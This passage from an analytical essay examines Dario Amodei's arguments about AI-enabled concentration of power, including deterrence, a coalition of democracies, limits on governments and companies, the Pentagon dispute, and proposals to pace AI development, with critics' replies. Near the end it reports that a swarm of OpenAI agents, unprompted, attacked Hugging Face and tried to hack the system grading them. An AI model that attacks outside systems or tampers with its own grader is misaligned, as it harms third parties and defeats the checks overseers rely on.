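Amodei ranks the actors who might abuse AI by their access to it, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there.

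Democracies with leading AI come next. Their laws normally keep the army and intelligence services from turning on the population. In the United States, for example, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts using the army as police. Amodei fears that governments could get around such safeguards because AI tools take so few people to operate, and he notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

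Amodei worries less about undemocratic states that host large datacentres. These states can't build frontier models, but they could seize the datacentres and use the AI running there. He ranks AI companies last. They have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to name his own industry, and warns that companies could use their products to brainwash their customers.

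The order depends on the tool. Companies have no army or police, so ranking them low makes sense for drones, but they arguably belong at the top for propaganda through a personal AI because they already run the assistants people confide in. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu and Amodei work for competitors, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's side.

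In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats companies more like governments. He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the character of a state, and writes that it may not be safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies.

### Deterrence, countermeasures and a balance of power

Amodei responds to several objections that these dangers are exaggerated. One is that a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate against anyone who invades with drones. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also disregard the threat, since a government may not be willing to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, had similarly argued that a lead in AI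 could upset deterrence, for instance through impenetrable missile defences.

These are possibilities, and Amodei concludes only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That is reasonable, but an attacker would have to be almost certain of stopping every missile, and it couldn't rehearse against the real defences. He also suggests that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without ever having a clear moment to retaliate. That suggestion is no stronger than his claim about mass persuasion, on which it depends. But deterrence doesn't protect people from their own government, so his warning about repression at home stands even if nuclear weapons still prevent conquest.

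Another objection is that defences will improve too, since drones can fight drones, cyberdefence can keep up with cyberattack, and people can learn to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that all of this will require AI as strong as the attacker's. That is convincing for drones and hacking but less so for other defences. Countries can count paper ballots and judges can refuse warrants without AI. Teaching people to recognise propaganda also helps, though *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) found that the benefit of a single lesson fades. Amodei's reply is strongest for citizens of established autocracies, who have no independent judges or honest elections.

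If defence requires equally strong AI, safety depends on a balance of power. Amodei doubts such a balance would last, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader might gain a runaway advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI's role in building its successors has made it advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

Self-improving AI can make a country's lead matter much more without lengthening it. If two countries follow the same path of progress a year apart, the follower reaches each point a year after the leader, however fast progress becomes. If AI's capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. But if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3, the leader has doubled three times after 21 months, while the follower hasn't finished its first doubling.

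For the lead to grow when measured in time as well, the leader needs something the follower can't get. Anthropic thinks this is computing power, which lets a laboratory run more experiments, find better algorithms and build models that help with the next round. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet it says only that American AI models are ahead by "at least several months". One reason it gives is distillation, in which Chinese laboratories use the output of American models to imitate their abilities, and as long as followers can do this, a leader will find it hard to extend its lead.

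Amodei's best reply is that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. The superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are in a similar position. Such regimes might not be perfectly stable, because whoever could change the AI's instructions could depose the ruler, but that would not free the population. Staying ahead of China is therefore not enough for a democracy, because it could become one of the autocratic blocs itself.

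### What a Chinese lead would mean

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead in AI would allow the CCP to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) calls this danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or trained engineers. A country with a better model still has to mine minerals, build drones and move them to a battlefield, and its lead may vanish with the next release.

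Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption that AI built by the Chinese state will obey that state.

Amodei's other essays add some detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects AI research to improve drones and speed up their manufacture. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a country of 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million of them to making drones, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic acknowledges that having the best models is not enough and that countries also compete to put AI to use at home and abroad. Bauschard is right that a step is missing, because none of this shows how long it would take to turn better designs into a working army, and Amodei's own definition of powerful AI allows that the physical world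 may slow such AI down.

Amodei can fear both that AI will obey a government and that it will escape a government's control, since it might obey one government and escape another. He would be inconsistent only if he treated both outcomes as certain.

Bauschard's objection applies much more to conquest than to repression at home. The CCP could watch and influence people in China with AI that is several months or even years behind the world's best.

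### When the economy no longer needs most people

Amodei also describes how power could become concentrated without drones or propaganda. He argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If AI does most of the work, ordinary people lose that leverage, and a small, very rich group could control government policy through its influence. This resembles his argument about repression, since workers who can strike limit the powerful much as soldiers who can refuse orders do.

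To show how concentrated wealth already is, Amodei compares today's largest fortune with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2% of American GDP. The same share would be about $600 billion today, and in January 2026 Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion, or about 2.3%. Amodei admits that wealth and annual output are different kinds of quantity, but he considers the comparison a fair benchmark for extreme wealth.

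He thinks AI could take this much further. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If an AI company supplied labour at 20% of the human cost and won a quarter of the market, its revenue would be about $3 trillion a year. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies worth around $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been promoting a total potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public.

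The Rockefeller comparison shows that wealth is concentrated, but it doesn't show that citizens have lost control. Rockefeller needed workers, and the American government broke up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. Retired people have little economic leverage but plenty of political influence, because they vote. Votes might therefore also protect people whose work nobody needs, as long as the AI's owners can't buy or ignore the result. Amodei worries that the interests of the government and the technology companies are already becoming tied together, because spending on datacentres accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth. He thinks this has made the companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government opposed to regulating AI.

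## What Amodei proposes, and what critics answer

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and he wants limits on what those democracies and their AI companies may do with it. Since September 2026 he has also wanted the leading companies to slow down. These aims partly conflict. An army that can hold off an autocracy could also help its own government become autocratic, and a country that slows down may lose its lead.

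### A coalition with a lead

Under the entente strategy Amodei proposed in 2024, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more capable AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

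He likens the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Nuclear technology shared for peaceful use can be diverted to weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. A country that receives AI for its hospitals could likewise use it against dissidents, unless the coalition kept control of the models.

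In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei sets stricter conditions. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and harmonise the approval of new drugs. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. The United States itself would currently fall short, because some of those safeguards would close gaps he finds in American law.

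Amodei considers export controls perhaps the most important single measure, because chips and the tools to make them are the main bottleneck in building powerful AI. He judges China to be several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. Some opponents of the controls argue that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China all year. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

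In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid squandering it. But a large lead could provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. The better the controls work, the stronger that motive becomes. Amodei would offer adversaries shared benefits as a peaceful alternative, but they would have to trust a coalition that had just gained military superiority over them.

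### The case against racing

The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the entente would endanger its own members. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Whichever country built it first would then lose control of it. He also thinks an American race for AGI virtually guarantees a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety.

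Tegmark would instead go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that they could control it. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

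Whether he is right depends on how likely attempts to control AGI are to fail and on how China would respond to American restraint. If China built AGI regardless, American restraint would not remove the danger, and it would give China the advantage if control turned out to be possible. But if racing makes failure much more likely, or if American restraint would lead China to show restraint too, the entente is not worth the risk. Amodei accepts much of this reasoning but disagrees about the probabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

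*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply in the magazine Current Affairs to Amodei's January essay, objects to the way he sorts countries. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, which doesn't tell us whether it threatens anyone else. The magazine would sort countries by how aggressive they are, and it considers the United States far more aggressive than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. The word "entente" recalls the alliances that preceded the First World War.

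The magazine leaves out how much of the essay concerns abuse by democracies, which Amodei ranks as the second most worrying group. Still, its distinction shows a gap in his proposals. His firmest limits protect a democracy's own citizens, so a government could respect all of them and still use AI to bully its neighbours. Only his proposed international taboo, which would cover some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, addresses that.

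The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises another objection. It accepts Amodei's view of the scale of the risk and concludes from it that governance must extend beyond the coalition. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying the safety of frontier AI, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join his coalition, but the institute wants the countries outside it to have a say from the start.

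### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban outright the domestic use of two of the four tools he fears, mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow the other two, autonomous weapons and strategic AI, with guardrails, because democracies may need both to defend themselves.

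Amodei doubts that existing American law is enough. He argues that the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe it all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

In June, Amodei offered four specific ideas:

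- **Accountable weapons:** autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officers. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight.
- **No domestic use:** neither the army nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons against Americans.
- **No bulk purchases of data:** the government could no longer buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
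- **Equal AI in legal disputes:** anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

The data rule is the easiest to write into law, since it closes a known loophole. The off switch would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide, but only if the executive couldn't disconnect it. Training weapons to recognise legitimate authority is harder, because in an attempted coup both sides would claim to be legitimate.

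None of the four ideas deals with propaganda, although Amodei says it should be forbidden. This may be because propaganda is hard to define. Governments run vaccination campaigns and defend their policies every day, and a law would have to distinguish this from manipulation. A narrower first step would be to ban secretly instructing AI assistants to favour the government.

Amodei also hopes that limits at home would set a precedent for an international taboo. He suggests treating mass surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI as crimes against humanity in some cases, and raises the possibility that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese government could easily read that as a call for its overthrow, which puts the taboo in tension with his later request for Chinese cooperation.

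### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has tried to enforce two of these limits. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's position on weapons was stricter than the principle in Amodei's essay. In a February 2026 statement, Amodei explained that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them.

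The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

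The case shows that a contract is a weak safeguard, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can punish the supplier or find another one. A reasonable democratic objection to Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Both points favour putting the limits into law, as Amodei proposed in June. Until Congress acts, though, the choice is between a company's limits and those in existing law.

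### Limits on AI companies

Amodei suggests that companies could publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda in their own favour. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

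Anthropic has also instructed Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The instruction is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power requires, following the same reasoning as Amodei's argument about soldiers. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly.

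If this worked, Claude could still refuse orders after replacing human officials. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, and because every copy of a model has the same training, copies of Claude are likely to make the same mistake about an order on which officials might have reached different decisions. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

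Another question is who controls Anthropic. In June, Amodei pointed to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission. Fortune described the full arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), after the company filed to go public in October. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

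This protects Anthropic from investors who might put profit before safety, but it gives the public no comparable protection from the founders, because the public doesn't elect the founders or the trustees.

### Amodei as one of the unelected few

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants to make compulsory. He objects most concretely to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He argues that evaluators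 who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply to work there.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block the release of a model, and in November he included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. Requiring evaluators by law would meet part of Karpf's objection, but they would still need independent pay and enough staff.

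Another limitation of the June proposal is that it again leaves out propaganda. The mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only for those risks. A model that was exceptionally good at persuading people could pass every test. Amodei wants to keep the government's power narrow so that officials can't use it to punish companies for their politics, which is a sensible concern.

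The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a more basic objection. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed this, and wrote that a constant theme of his essays is "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. Nobody has voted to build it, and Lovely thinks nobody would.

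Democracies usually regulate technologies after they are invented, as they did with cars and electricity, rather than voting on them beforehand. But Amodei can't rely heavily on this precedent, because he compares AI to nuclear weapons. Lovely asks whether anyone would let an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear bomb decide how much say governments should have.

Amodei's answers on this point are tentative. Lovely quotes a September interview in which CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and suggested "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which would take years to set up. In February he had said that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that legislatures were too slow for this today. He also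 expects powerful AI within a few years, so the institutions he thinks should make the most important decisions may not be ready in time.

### From scaling quickly to pacing

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly. In January 2026 he still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if export controls gave them some time to spare.

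By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

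He also thinks a delay would be useful now. In 2023, he writes, studying the dangers of AI agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

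On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Its wait is probably shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would delay them all equally.

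In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes an unfriendly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that a law could become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Spending the lead

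Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Bauschard recounts the September essay's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The lead has therefore become time that democracies can use for safety.

Amodei writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead looks too short to provide that time, since Anthropic says American models are ahead of China's by "at least several months". Democracies would need to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Export controls could widen it. If Chinese companies are six months behind and the controls halve their speed, they will need a year to reach today's American level, which doubles the time available.

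Leavy (2026) objects in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down helps China. Democracies could avoid this by slowing down by less than their lead, but they would have to know how large it is. Laboratories can keep their best models secret, and a government that overestimated its lead would discover the mistake only after the lead was gone.

Persuading China is difficult for the opposite reason. The September essay also asked Washington to withhold chips from China and crack down on smuggling and Chinese access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.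 China might still agree to some safety measures, because losing control of AI would also threaten the CCP, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Beijing would be much less likely to accept an agreement that kept China in second place.

Pacing also weakens the original case for the entente. In 2024, Amodei hoped that even a temporary lead might become a lasting advantage, strong enough to make autocracies give up competing. If democracies use their lead for safety, they can't also use it to build that advantage. A deal with Beijing on the speed of AI development would also do little for people in China, because their government could keep using the AI it already has to watch them.
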